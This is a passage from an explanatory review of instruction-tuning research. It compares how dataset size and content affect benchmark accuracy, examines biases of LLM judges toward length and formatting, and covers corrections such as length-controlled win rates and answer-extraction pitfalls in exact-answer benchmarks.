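Dong and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of data, along with coding exercises, and varied one part of the mixture at a time. First they held the chat data at 1,344 examples and increased the mathematics and coding data from 1/256 of the total to all of it. The 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 18.3% to 47.7%, while its MT-Bench grade stayed between 5.07 and 5.17. Then they kept all the mathematics and coding data and increased the chat examples from 336 to 86,060. The MT-Bench grade rose from 4.69 to 5.76, while GSM8K accuracy stayed between 47.2% and 48.5%.

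The two scores depended on different examples, as in the Tulu 3 tests that removed one kind of data at a time. This is a little surprising here, because MT-Bench includes mathematics and coding questions. GPT-4's overall grade was no higher for a model that could solve more than twice as many school mathematics problems.

### A formula for accuracy

Raghavendra and colleagues went further and fitted a curve to accuracy as the dataset grows. They tuned base models on 100, 500, 1,000 and more examples of a task, until they ran out of data. Accuracy P, in per cent, roughly followed a power law in the number of examples D:

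P = a · D^(1/b)

The coefficient a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how slowly it rises. Doubling the data multiplies accuracy by 2^(1/b), whatever the initial dataset size.

For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives 19.47 × 1,000^(1/7.66), or 48.0%, close to the 46.5% it scored in the comparison with LIMA. Doubling the data multiplies the predicted accuracy by 2^(1/7.66), or 1.095, so 2,000 examples should give 52.5%. That is a gain of about 4.5 points, and each later thousand examples adds less.

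The next table shows the same calculation for all five Llama-3 8B curves. HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but many more unit tests. Conifer and Dolly are alternative training sets for IFEval, the test of checkable instructions.

| Test and training data | b | Relative gain per doubling | Fitted accuracy at 1,000 | Fitted accuracy with all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7.66 | 9.5% | 48.0 | 62.4 (7,500 examples) |
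| Multihop questions | 7.77 | 9.3% | 28.1 | 31.9 (2,700) |
| HumanEval+ | 23.43 | 3.0% | 36.4 | 40.2 (10,000) |
| IFEval, Conifer data | 11.90 | 6.0% | 55.5 | 63.5 (5,000) |
| IFEval, Dolly data | 21.12 | 3.3% | 42.9 | 48.8 (15,000) |

Accuracy in mathematics clearly hadn't reached its limit at 1,000 examples. Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar trend on GSM1k, a newer private test they used to check whether leaked test questions explained the result. The coding result is much weaker, since ten times as much data adds under four points, or about six problems out of 164, which is well within the margin of error.

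The exact form of the law is less certain than the upward trend. Each curve fits two coefficients to only a handful of dataset sizes, so other slowly rising curves would probably fit about as well. On multihop questions, the formula gives 28% at 1,000 examples, but the model scored 36% in the comparison with LIMA. That test has only 100 questions, so the gap could be due to chance. The law also can't hold indefinitely, since the mathematics curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.

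The coefficients also show that the choice of training data and base model matters, as well as dataset size. On the fitted curves, about 220 Conifer examples raise the IFEval score as much as 15,000 Dolly examples. Conifer's prompts contain many explicit constraints, as IFEval's do, while Dolly's are ordinary requests, such as how to start running. The base model matters even more. Llama-3 8B reaches about 36% on GSM8K with 100 examples, while the older Llama-2 7B reaches about 22% with all 7,500. The paper set out to challenge the superficial alignment hypothesis, but this comparison provides some good evidence for the origin claim. However, the two base models differ in more than one way.

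### Which errors disappear

More examples could raise accuracy by teaching the model the expected format or by improving its reasoning. To find out which, Raghavendra and colleagues collected wrong answers from four versions of Llama-3 8B: the base model and copies tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. GPT-4o labelled the errors. On GSM8K, it checked separately for wrong format, wrong arithmetic and wrong reasoning, so one answer could be labelled with all three.

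Format errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the dataset grew. The multihop questions and Llama-3 70B showed the same pattern. Better formatting therefore can't explain much of the later improvement. This argument is fairly convincing, but it doesn't show whether the examples taught the model new skills or elicited ones it already had.

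Raghavendra and colleagues add a statistical argument that is much less convincing. They report that the total number of mistakes in mathematics has an r² (squared correlation) of 0.98 with reasoning errors and 0.93 with format errors. For multihop questions, the figures are 0.99 and 0.83. But each r² comes from only four versions of the model. The usual approximation therefore gives the 0.93 a 95% interval from nearly 0 to nearly 1, which makes the difference between 0.98 and 0.93 meaningless.

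The correlation with reasoning errors also comes partly from how the errors were counted. GPT-4o checked for these errors only in wrong answers, and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem usually contains a reasoning mistake. Fewer wrong answers would then mean fewer reasoning errors, whatever had caused the improvement.

### Larger datasets from different sources

*Style over Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of *Style Outweighs Substance*, makes the strongest claim for size, that "more is more in alignment". The researchers built SOS-Bench, a set of about 152,000 questions with known answers that test world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then compared versions of Llama-3 8B tuned on different public datasets. All three scores rose with dataset size, and instruction following rose most. Arena-Hard, the only test with a judge, was the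 exception. The researchers concluded that dataset size and prompt diversity predicted the SOS-Bench scores better than the data selection method did.

Their evidence comes from comparing datasets that differ in much more than size. The table shows results for three of them before and after DPO, with sizes in thousands of examples. UltraChat contains dialogues between two copies of ChatGPT, and Magpie contains conversations that researchers obtained by giving a finished chat model an empty prompt.

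| Tuning | Size | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 200 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 260 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| Tulu 2 mixture | 330 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu 2 mixture, then DPO | 390 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 450 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 510 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

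Magpie was the largest of the three datasets, but before DPO it had the lowest scores for instruction following and safety and by far the highest Arena-Hard score. The Tulu 2 mixture led on all three exact-answer scores and had the lowest judge score. In these three cases the kind of data mattered more than the amount, though the overall trend may well be real.

The paper's table of specialist datasets shows a similar pattern. MetaMath has 400,000 mathematics examples, yet the model tuned on it averaged 3.3% on hard mathematics tests. The model tuned on FLAN, which has 1.9 million examples of mostly older language tasks, averaged 7.5%. The models with the best scores in the table were tuned on 3 and 4 million examples, and both had also gone through preference optimisation.

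Training settings were also uncontrolled, because some of the models came from other laboratories. A model that Feuer and colleagues trained on UltraChat themselves averaged 18.5% on LiveBench, while an UltraChat model they downloaded averaged 14.1%. They consider the results similar, but a gap of that size could easily change a model's rank. When they repeated the analysis with models based on Mistral-7B included, the trends kept the same direction, but all the correlations became weaker.

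The DPO results are easier to interpret, since each comparison starts from the same tuned model. About 60,000 preference pairs raised Magpie's Arena-Hard score by 22.8 points and lowered its world-knowledge score by 1.8. World-knowledge scores fell in all three comparisons, each time by more than the margin of error for a difference, which is about 0.7 points. Instruction-following scores changed little, and all the changes were within that measure's much wider margins of error. So preference data can raise a judge's score a lot even when more instruction data barely changes it.

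However, preference optimisation doesn't always lower knowledge scores. Feuer and colleagues kept the preference data the same but replaced DPO with a method called ORPO on the UltraChat model, and the world-knowledge score rose slightly, from 23.2 to 23.6. Their "world knowledge" score also includes mathematics and reasoning tests, and DPO brought large gains on tests of this kind for Tulu 3 and Olmo 3. The difference may again come from the choice of preference data.

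### Why 1,000 examples can match 56,200

The finding that size matters most seems to contradict Jha and colleagues, whose 1,000 random Instruct examples gave as high a benchmark average as all 56,200. One difference is that the datasets in Feuer and colleagues' tables are larger. They run from 106,000 examples to 4 million, so the smallest is nearly twice the size of Jha's largest. Benchmark scores could be flat over the smaller sizes and rise over the larger ones, but that would be odd, because extra data usually helps less as a dataset grows.

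The range of dataset sizes can't be the main explanation. On the curve Raghavendra and colleagues fitted for GSM8K, a 56-fold increase in examples, such as from 134 to 7,500, raises accuracy by 69%. But all of those extra examples were problems like the ones in the test. Jha's extra examples covered many tasks, and the score was an average over 34 benchmarks, most of which had little to do with any given example. An average like that can hide gains on individual benchmarks, such as the full dataset's gain on MMLU.

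The two studies also varied size in different ways. Jha and colleagues took a random sample from a single dataset, so the small and large versions had the same mix of content. Feuer and colleagues compared datasets from different developers, and a developer who collects a million examples has probably also covered more kinds of task. Jha's design isolates the effect of size better. Feuer's is closer to the choice developers face, but it can't show that a dataset did well because it was large.

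A much bigger controlled study supports Jha's result. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models, using ten datasets and 12 base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They scored the models on ten exact-answer tests and two judge-scored tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. For three of the base models, they compared training on random samples of 1,000 and 20,000 examples. The larger samples did not consistently improve accuracy.

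Most of the datasets cover one area, such as coding or mathematics, while the tests cover several, so adding data was unlikely to raise all the scores. The content of the data did affect the results. Even at 1,000 examples, the two mathematics datasets raised GSM8K and MATH scores in particular, and the FLAN data lowered most scores but not the one on Natural Questions, which is among its sources. LIMA did no better than 1,000 random examples from Alpaca or UltraChat, so its careful selection brought no visible advantage on these newer base models.

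Harada and colleagues found that, across all pairs of datasets and tests, the similarity of the texts had a correlation of only 0.11 with the gain in score, which was not statistically significant. This seems to go against the idea that the relevance of the data matters most, although similar wording is a crude measure of relevance, and mathematics data still helped with mathematics and code with coding. Low perplexity of the training text under the base model was a better predictor, which fits the view that tuning works best when it draws on what the model has already learnt.

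More training data can lower factual accuracy even when it matches the test. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) tested five models on factual questions without giving them access to any documents. Accuracy improved as the number of training examples rose from 60 to 240, then usually declined. With 1,920 examples, the result depended heavily on how well the model knew the facts in those examples before training. This is consistent with the gain from Gudibande's 6,000 synthetic questions, because that experiment compared 6,000 examples with none. A few hundred might have done as well or better.

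The number of examples may be the wrong way to measure a dataset. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how many kinds of task a dataset covers and how much information each example carries. Simple estimates of these two properties explained most of the variation in validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts responses held out of its training data. That would help explain why 1,000 varied examples can match a much larger but repetitive set. But validation loss doesn't measure a judge's preference or the accuracy of a model's answers, and Zhou and colleagues had found that perplexity, a similar measure, was a poor guide to the quality of LIMA's answers.

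## Why do judges prefer answers that are no more accurate?

Judges tend to favour long, neatly formatted answers, and they usually have no answer key. Most of the prompts used also have no single right answer. Correcting for one of these causes can leave the others in place.

### Length and formatting

Wang and colleagues found a 0.96 correlation between win rates and the number of unique tokens, which suggests that judges reward long, varied answers. The researchers did not believe that GPT-4 was merely counting tokens, because it did well on other tasks. Some of the correlation must reflect real quality, since a good cover letter, for example, usually needs more than a few words.

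The training data largely determine how long a model's answers are. Of the twelve single datasets, ShareGPT, Open Assistant and GPT4-Alpaca had the longest responses and produced the three highest win rates. Across all twelve, the rank correlation between average response length in the training data and win rate is 0.81, computed from the published figures.

Datasets differ in much more than length, so Dubois and colleagues varied the length of answers from the same model. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible, then to give as much detail as possible, and compared both sets with its standard answers. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed ones 64.3%. The detailed answers may have been more useful, but the model was no more capable.

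Newer judges differ in how much they favour length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Another 50 pairs showed the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with headings, bold text and bullet points. An unbiased judge would have called every pair a tie. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so +0.40 could mean 70% against 30%.

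| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

With only 50 pairs, the length scores for Claude and GPT-4o are probably too close to zero to show any preference. All five judges took content into account. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, each chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

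Two people also compared 30 of the formatting pairs and preferred markdown in 57% of them on average. Four of the five judges preferred it in 73 to 97% of the same pairs. The human sample is tiny, but the gap is large enough to suggest that these judges favour formatting more than people do. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges also favour length more than people do, and that rich formatting sways both judges and people.

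Judges may also favour writing that resembles their own, which matters when GPT-4 judges models tuned on GPT-4's answers. This effect seems smaller than the differences between models. When Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models, all three ranked them in the same order.

### How much weight does correctness get?

Feuer and colleagues tried to measure how judges weigh style against substance. They rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge compared two answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. They then calculated how closely the score on each criterion tracked the overall score across the tested models. The table gives the average correlation for four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

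| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

They concluded that judges put style ahead of factual accuracy. The correlations only weakly support this. Although a correlation of 0.88 is high, the same judge gave all six verdicts in one reply, so a good general impression could have raised several of them together. In 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, a single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation in style, completeness and correctness alike.

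The definitions also make the scores harder to interpret. "Correctness" covered typos and following instructions as well as facts, and the judge's instructions included a note that short answers typically score higher on it. If the judge scored long answers higher overall, that note alone could have lowered the correlation. "Style" meant varied vocabulary and a friendly tone, and the instructions discouraged long lists, so a high style score is not the same as the preference for markdown that Soumik measured.

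Averaging also accounts for much of the 0.999 figure. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined the judges' raw scores on Arena-Hard. The five criteria together explained about 74% of the variation in the overall verdict when GPT-4o mini was the judge, but only about a tenth when the judge was DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. After the Bradley–Terry step that turns verdicts into a ranking, the criteria seemed to explain everything. Most pairs of criteria also had rank correlations above 0.93 with each other, so it is nearly impossible to tell how much weight any one of them carried.

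An experiment that altered the answers gives better evidence. Feuer and colleagues made several altered versions of the responses from their top-scoring model, a Llama-3 8B tuned on Magpie and then with DPO. For one version, they changed one important fact in each response by hand. For the others, they told GPT-4o mini to make the responses repetitive, concise or sarcastic without changing the facts. GPT-4o mini then judged all the versions.

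Relative to its original score, factual errors lowered the model's score by 13%, repetitive wording by 8%, concise answers by 63%, and sarcastic answers by 96%. A model with a 40% win rate would drop to about 35% with the errors and to under 2% with the sarcasm.

The contrast is striking, but the alterations differed in size. In one sample response, a long plan for building a chatbot that answers questions about files, the researchers reversed only the advice about formatting the data consistently. The sarcastic rewrite, written under instructions to annoy the reader, changed nearly every sentence. The concise rewrite dropped useful details, such as what each suggested software library is for. The researchers didn't ask people to rate the altered answers, and many people would surely have disliked the sarcastic ones too.

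It is also unclear whether the judge noticed the errors but gave them little weight, or missed them. The rewritten instructions also told the judge not to write its own answer first, as it usually does on Arena-Hard, but in a separate check, dropping that step had very little effect on the judgments. The experiment covers one model's answers and one fairly small judge, so the 13% is not a general estimate of how much an error affects a judgment.

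Some superficial tricks fail. Padding answers with academic references cut the score by almost half, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary.

### Judging without an answer key

The program that grades GSM8K checks each answer against the correct number. A judge comparing two answers usually has only the question and the answers themselves, so it must solve the problem itself or rely on how the answers read. This probably explains much of why GPT-4o preferred the chat-tuned model that got most of its school mathematics problems wrong.

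Judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit, according to research reviewed in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) found similar leniency in a recent judge, GPT-5.4, when it graded a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. On a 0-to-2 scale, GPT-5.4 gave the answers an average of 1.44 for correctness, while human raters gave them 1.24. The averages for whether the answers were grounded in the source documents were almost equal, at 1.67 and 1.63.

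The judge had the retrieved passages, so it could check directly whether an answer was grounded in them, but the passages may not have shown whether the answer was correct. Agreement on individual answers was modest for both measures, with a weighted kappa of 0.40 for grounding and 0.14 for correctness, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This was a small test of one chatbot.

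Judges of answers about images seem to use a shortcut, which is to pick the more informative answer. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges chose correctly in over 65% of comparisons when the more informative answer was correct in 68% of them. After the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was correct only 50% of the time, the judges' accuracy fell to just above chance. Both results are close to what a judge would score by always picking the more informative answer.

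### Prompts with nothing to check

A win rate could be a poor measure of accuracy even if the judge caught every error, because the prompts may seldom test accuracy. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts come from five collections of requests to assistants, and many are for advice, explanations or pieces of writing.

Suppose a tenth of the prompts have a checkable answer, and one model's accuracy on these is 30 percentage points higher than its opponent's. If the two are otherwise evenly matched and the judge is perfect, the better model has a win rate of 65% on the checkable prompts and 50% on the rest. Its overall win rate is 51.5%, and the difference from 50% is within AlpacaEval's margin of error. The overall win rate would therefore not reveal a large gain in accuracy, even with a perfect judge.

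Harder prompts don't necessarily solve this. The main part of Arena-Hard v2.0 has 253 coding prompts and 247 mathematics prompts, yet Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, could check the answers to only four of the 500. The subject of the prompts may also matter less than expected. When Feuer and colleagues replaced the original Arena-Hard questions with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, the ranking of models hardly changed. They inferred that judges' scores depend little on specialist knowledge, though the rankings might also be similar because generally better models lead on both sets.

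### Removing the effect of length

The best-known correction is the length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with three terms:

P(model m beats baseline b on prompt x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(M + L + I))

- M = θm − θb, the general difference between the two models;
- L = φ · tanh((length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / s), the effect of length, where s is the standard deviation of the length differences;
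- I = (ψm − ψb) · γx, an adjustment for how hard prompt x is for the baseline.

The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty γx once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and fit the other coefficients for each model separately. They then set L to zero, as if both answers were equally long, and average the predicted probabilities over all the prompts. When a model is compared with itself, all three terms are zero, so the result is 50%, as it should be.

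In an example with invented numbers, a model has M = −0.4 and φ = 1, and I = 0 for a certain prompt. Its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so L = tanh(1) = 0.76. The sum is 0.36, and the predicted chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^−0.36), or 59%. With L set to zero, the sum is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%, so the model was favored only because its answer was longer.

The next table shows how the correction changed the win rates of real models given the concise, standard and detailed instructions. All figures are win rates in per cent against GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers.

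| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: standard | Raw: detailed | Controlled: concise | Controlled: standard | Controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The correction greatly reduces the effect of the instructions but does not remove it. It also moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4 up 20 places on the leaderboard and moved several open models trained with preference optimisation down.

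A developer could try to exploit the correction by cutting a model's worst answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to their shortness. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the controlled win rate was 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%.

Across 38 models, correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena records human votes, so this shows better agreement with people's preferences and doesn't directly measure accuracy. The Tulu 3 experiments are more informative about accuracy, because removing the mathematics data lowered GSM8K accuracy but barely changed the length-controlled win rates. Length control doesn't change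 the mix of prompts or give the judge reference answers.

Removing the effect of answer length can slightly improve results on tests where one answer in each pair is labelled as better. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* did this for 33 reward models, which score responses for use in preference optimisation. Their results on RewardBench, a test of this kind, improved by 3.11 points on average.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

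Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, applied the same idea to human votes and added formatting. Their version of the Bradley–Terry model includes four measures of style:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB + γ1z1 + γ2z2 + γ3z3 + γ4z4))

The z terms compare the two answers' length, headers, bold text and lists, and the γ coefficients show how much each one affects votes. The length term is the difference between the two token counts divided by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

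Length had by far the largest effect. When style was controlled for, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Part of the smaller models' original rank evidently came from presentation.

Li and colleagues point out that their analysis is observational. For example, working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and more likely to be right, so a regression that controls for length may remove credit for good reasoning as well as for padding. They did not test whether the adjusted ranking matched accuracy better. Style control has since become part of the official setup for Arena-Hard v2.0.

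### Telling the judge to put accuracy first

A simpler remedy would be to change the judge's instructions. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare the same GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini answers to the 500 Arena-Hard v2.0 prompts under different instructions. One set was the standard one, while another made factual and technical accuracy the main criterion, even when the less accurate response was more helpful.

GPT-4.1 mini's overall score moved by half a point, well within the margin of error. With the new instructions, the outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts, but repeating the standard setup changed it on 21.2%. The new instructions therefore had a small effect on individual verdicts, and the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. Yorke could not tell which set of verdicts was more accurate because there were almost no answers to check them against.

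Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models judge whether the answers in 600 question-answer pairs were accurate. The design of the instructions rarely changed how often the judges were right, but detailed instructions cut their leniency by 28.9 percentage points. Apparently, the judges accepted fewer inaccurate answers but rejected more accurate ones.

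More structured judging brings verdicts closer to people's. Soumik asked judges to reason step by step, score five criteria, including accuracy, and judge each pair of answers in both orders. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71.0%. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small and not statistically significant. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges that reasoned before answering were more resistant to every bias tested, including the bias towards length. Most of the judges in these studies are models from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

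### Reference answers and checklists

Giving the judge the correct answer addresses the problem more directly. Zheng and colleagues had already tried this in 2023. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 tests, but in 3 of 20 when its instructions included a reference answer.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and asks the judge only whether a freely written response matches the reference. This was significantly more accurate than using a judge without a reference, and also more accurate than multiple choice. It also changed the ranking of leading models. Of all the corrections, this one brings a judge's score closest to accuracy, but only by turning the test into an exact-answer benchmark that accepts different wordings. It can't correct a win rate on prompts that have no reference answer.

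A judge that relies on a reference answer may mark down a correct answer that the reference omits. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* notes that averaging several judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. It proposes combining a checklist of closed questions with checks against external knowledge. The judge answers each question, such as whether the response gives the right date, and a program adds up the score. Tone and layout then influence the score less, although someone still has to write questions that cover what matters.

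### When is a preference for style a mistake?

People who use an assistant want answers that are complete, easy to read and polite. Dubois and colleagues report that AlpacaEval's designers at first didn't control for length because people showed similar biases in the data they analysed. Longer answers also often contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a win rate into "desirability", which includes correctness, and "information mass", and finds that length affects verdicts through information mass. A user who asks how to prepare for a job interview may reasonably prefer the answer with more information.

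This is a good defence of win rates as a measure of how much people will like a model's answers. Preferring an answer with headings isn't an error when both answers are right or the prompt has no right answer. But researchers are wrong to treat that preference as evidence of what a model knows or can work out.

The defence is much weaker for questions that have a right answer. Someone who asks how much money a baker took in wants the correct amount, so a friendly explanation that ends in the wrong amount fails by the user's own standard. A judge that favours it has made a mistake even as a stand-in for the user.

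## When do exact-answer benchmarks mislead?

These studies use exact-answer benchmarks to determine which answers are wrong, but the benchmarks can grade answers incorrectly. A judge that appears to prefer a friendly wrong answer to a right one may therefore not have made a mistake. Even when the grading is correct, a higher score does not necessarily mean that a dataset made the model more capable.

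### Right answers that the program misses

In the invented problem about the baker, the correct answer is 76 dollars. Suppose a chat-tuned model gives that answer, then adds that the baker could earn a little more by selling the last 10 rolls at a discount. The LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used marking program, takes the last number in a GSM8K response as the answer, so it would extract 10 and mark the response wrong. A model tuned on GSM8K's own solutions rarely loses points this way because it ends with its answer.

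Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) used this program in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. When they had people extract badly formatted answers by hand for some of the models, their findings hardly changed. But they compared each model's scores on two similar tests, so a formatting problem that affected both tests equally would have cancelled out. It would not cancel out in a comparison of a chat-tuned model with a maths-tuned one.

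Multiple-choice scores can also mislead when models write out their answers. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching program found no answer in 21.8% of MMLU responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, but in only 2.6% from the 8-billion version and 0.9% from the 70-billion one. Part of the larger models' lead would therefore come from writing answers in a format the program could read.

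Exact-answer benchmarks can mislead when the prompt template keeps a model from answering. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test on which one model scored 1.0%, while the median for similar models was 91.9%. The template had caused the model to write nothing for 490 of 500 questions. Another model repeated the template's placeholder, "ANSWER: X", until it ran out of tokens. A better extraction program could not have recovered answers from these outputs.

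Trying several patterns in order reduces extraction failures. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looked for a GSM8K answer after four hash signs, then in a box, then after the words "the answer is", and took the last number only if all of these failed. This left fewer than 0.1% of responses without an answer. The extracted answers may still not be the intended ones, as in the baker example, where the program finds the wrong number.

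Raghavendra and colleagues did not report how often the marking program misread their LIMA-tuned model's answers on GSM8K. The estimate that GPT-4o preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16.2% of questions assumes that the model's accuracy was 14.7%. If it was 30.9% or more, the published figures no longer prove that GPT-4o chose any wrong answer over a right one. For that to be true, the program would have had to miss more than half of the model's correct answers. That seems unlikely, but only checking the responses themselves could rule it out.

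### The likeliest letter and the written answer

Scoring the most probable answer letter avoids having to search the model's text for its answer, and it works well for a base model when the prompt includes several example questions followed by their answer letters. A chat-tuned model may instead start its response with "Sure" or "The correct answer is", so its probabilities for A, B, C and D at that point can poorly predict the letter it eventually gives.

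*My Answer is C* (2024) compared two ways of scoring a model on MMLU, by the answer it writes and by the answer option with the highest first-token probability. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, the two methods gave different answers on 51.4% of questions. The model's accuracy was 41.0% by written answer and 34.9% by first-token probability. In one setting, where the prompt illustrated the required format with "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time.

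*Look at the Text* (2024) found that the choice of method can also change the ranking. The table gives zero-shot MMLU scores in per cent.

| Model | Most probable first letter | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama-2 13B Chat | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 30.2 | 50.8 |

Gemma ranks last by the first method and second by the other. A chat-tuned model can therefore score below its base model even if it has lost no knowledge. This may explain why MPT-30B lost 1.5 points on MMLU when Jha and colleagues tuned it on LIMA.

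Benchmark scores also depend on how the questions are formatted. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on its open models, gives the standard deviation of each model's MMLU score across 12 combinations of format and scoring method. It was 0.9 points for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 but 6.9 for Mistral 7B. Models tuned on different small datasets often differ by only one or two points on MMLU. Using the same format for every model makes the comparison fairer, but another format might still produce a different ranking.

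### What a few solved examples can do

In the zero-shot tests by Raghavendra and colleagues, training on 1,000 GSM8K examples looks far more effective than training on LIMA's. The comparison changes when it also includes the base model prompted with solved examples. The table gives scores in per cent for versions of Llama-3 8B on GSM8K and on GSM1k, a newer imitation of it.

| Version | Solved examples in the prompt | GSM8K | GSM1k |
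|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, as listed in *Gemma 2* | 5 | 45.7 | – |
| Base model, tested by Zhang | 5 from GSM8K's training set | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| Base model, tested by Zhang | 8 other problems | 54.7 | 53.4 |
| Tuned on LIMA | none | 14.7 | – |
| Tuned on 1,000 GSM8K examples | none | 46.5 | – |
| Tuned on all 7,500 (fitted curve) | none | 62.4 | – |
| Meta's instruct version, tested by Zhang | 5 from GSM8K's training set | 75.2 | 69.0 |
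| Meta's instruct version, tested by Zhang | 8 other problems | 77.4 | 75.1 |

Without any training, the base model scored between 45.7% and 54.7% with a handful of solved examples in its prompt, at least about as well as after tuning on 1,000 examples. On the curve that Raghavendra and colleagues fitted, a tuned model needs between 700 and 2,700 GSM8K examples to match those few-shot scores. Five or eight examples can hardly teach a model arithmetic, and the eight that worked best did not come from GSM8K. Most of the apparent gain from the first thousand training examples therefore probably comes from eliciting ability the base model already had.

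In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, while Raghavendra and colleagues sampled with some randomness and a penalty on repeated tokens. That penalty could hurt arithmetic, where the same numbers often recur, so the 46.5% score may underestimate the tuned model. A single study testing both models under the same settings would settle this.

The base model could solve about half of these problems when it had examples to follow, so LIMA's 14.7% means either that tuning on LIMA damaged that ability or that the zero-shot test didn't bring it out. Testing the LIMA-tuned model with solved examples would help show which, but Raghavendra and colleagues deliberately left such examples out.

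Some gains are larger than few-shot prompting can explain. The fitted accuracy with all 7,500 training examples is about 8 points above the best few-shot score. Meta's instruct version, which had far more training after the base stage, beat the base model by 25 points on GSM8K and 24 on GSM1k when both had the same five examples in the prompt. Because that gain held against a few-shot baseline and on new questions, it is much stronger evidence of improvement than the 32-point gap between the two small datasets.

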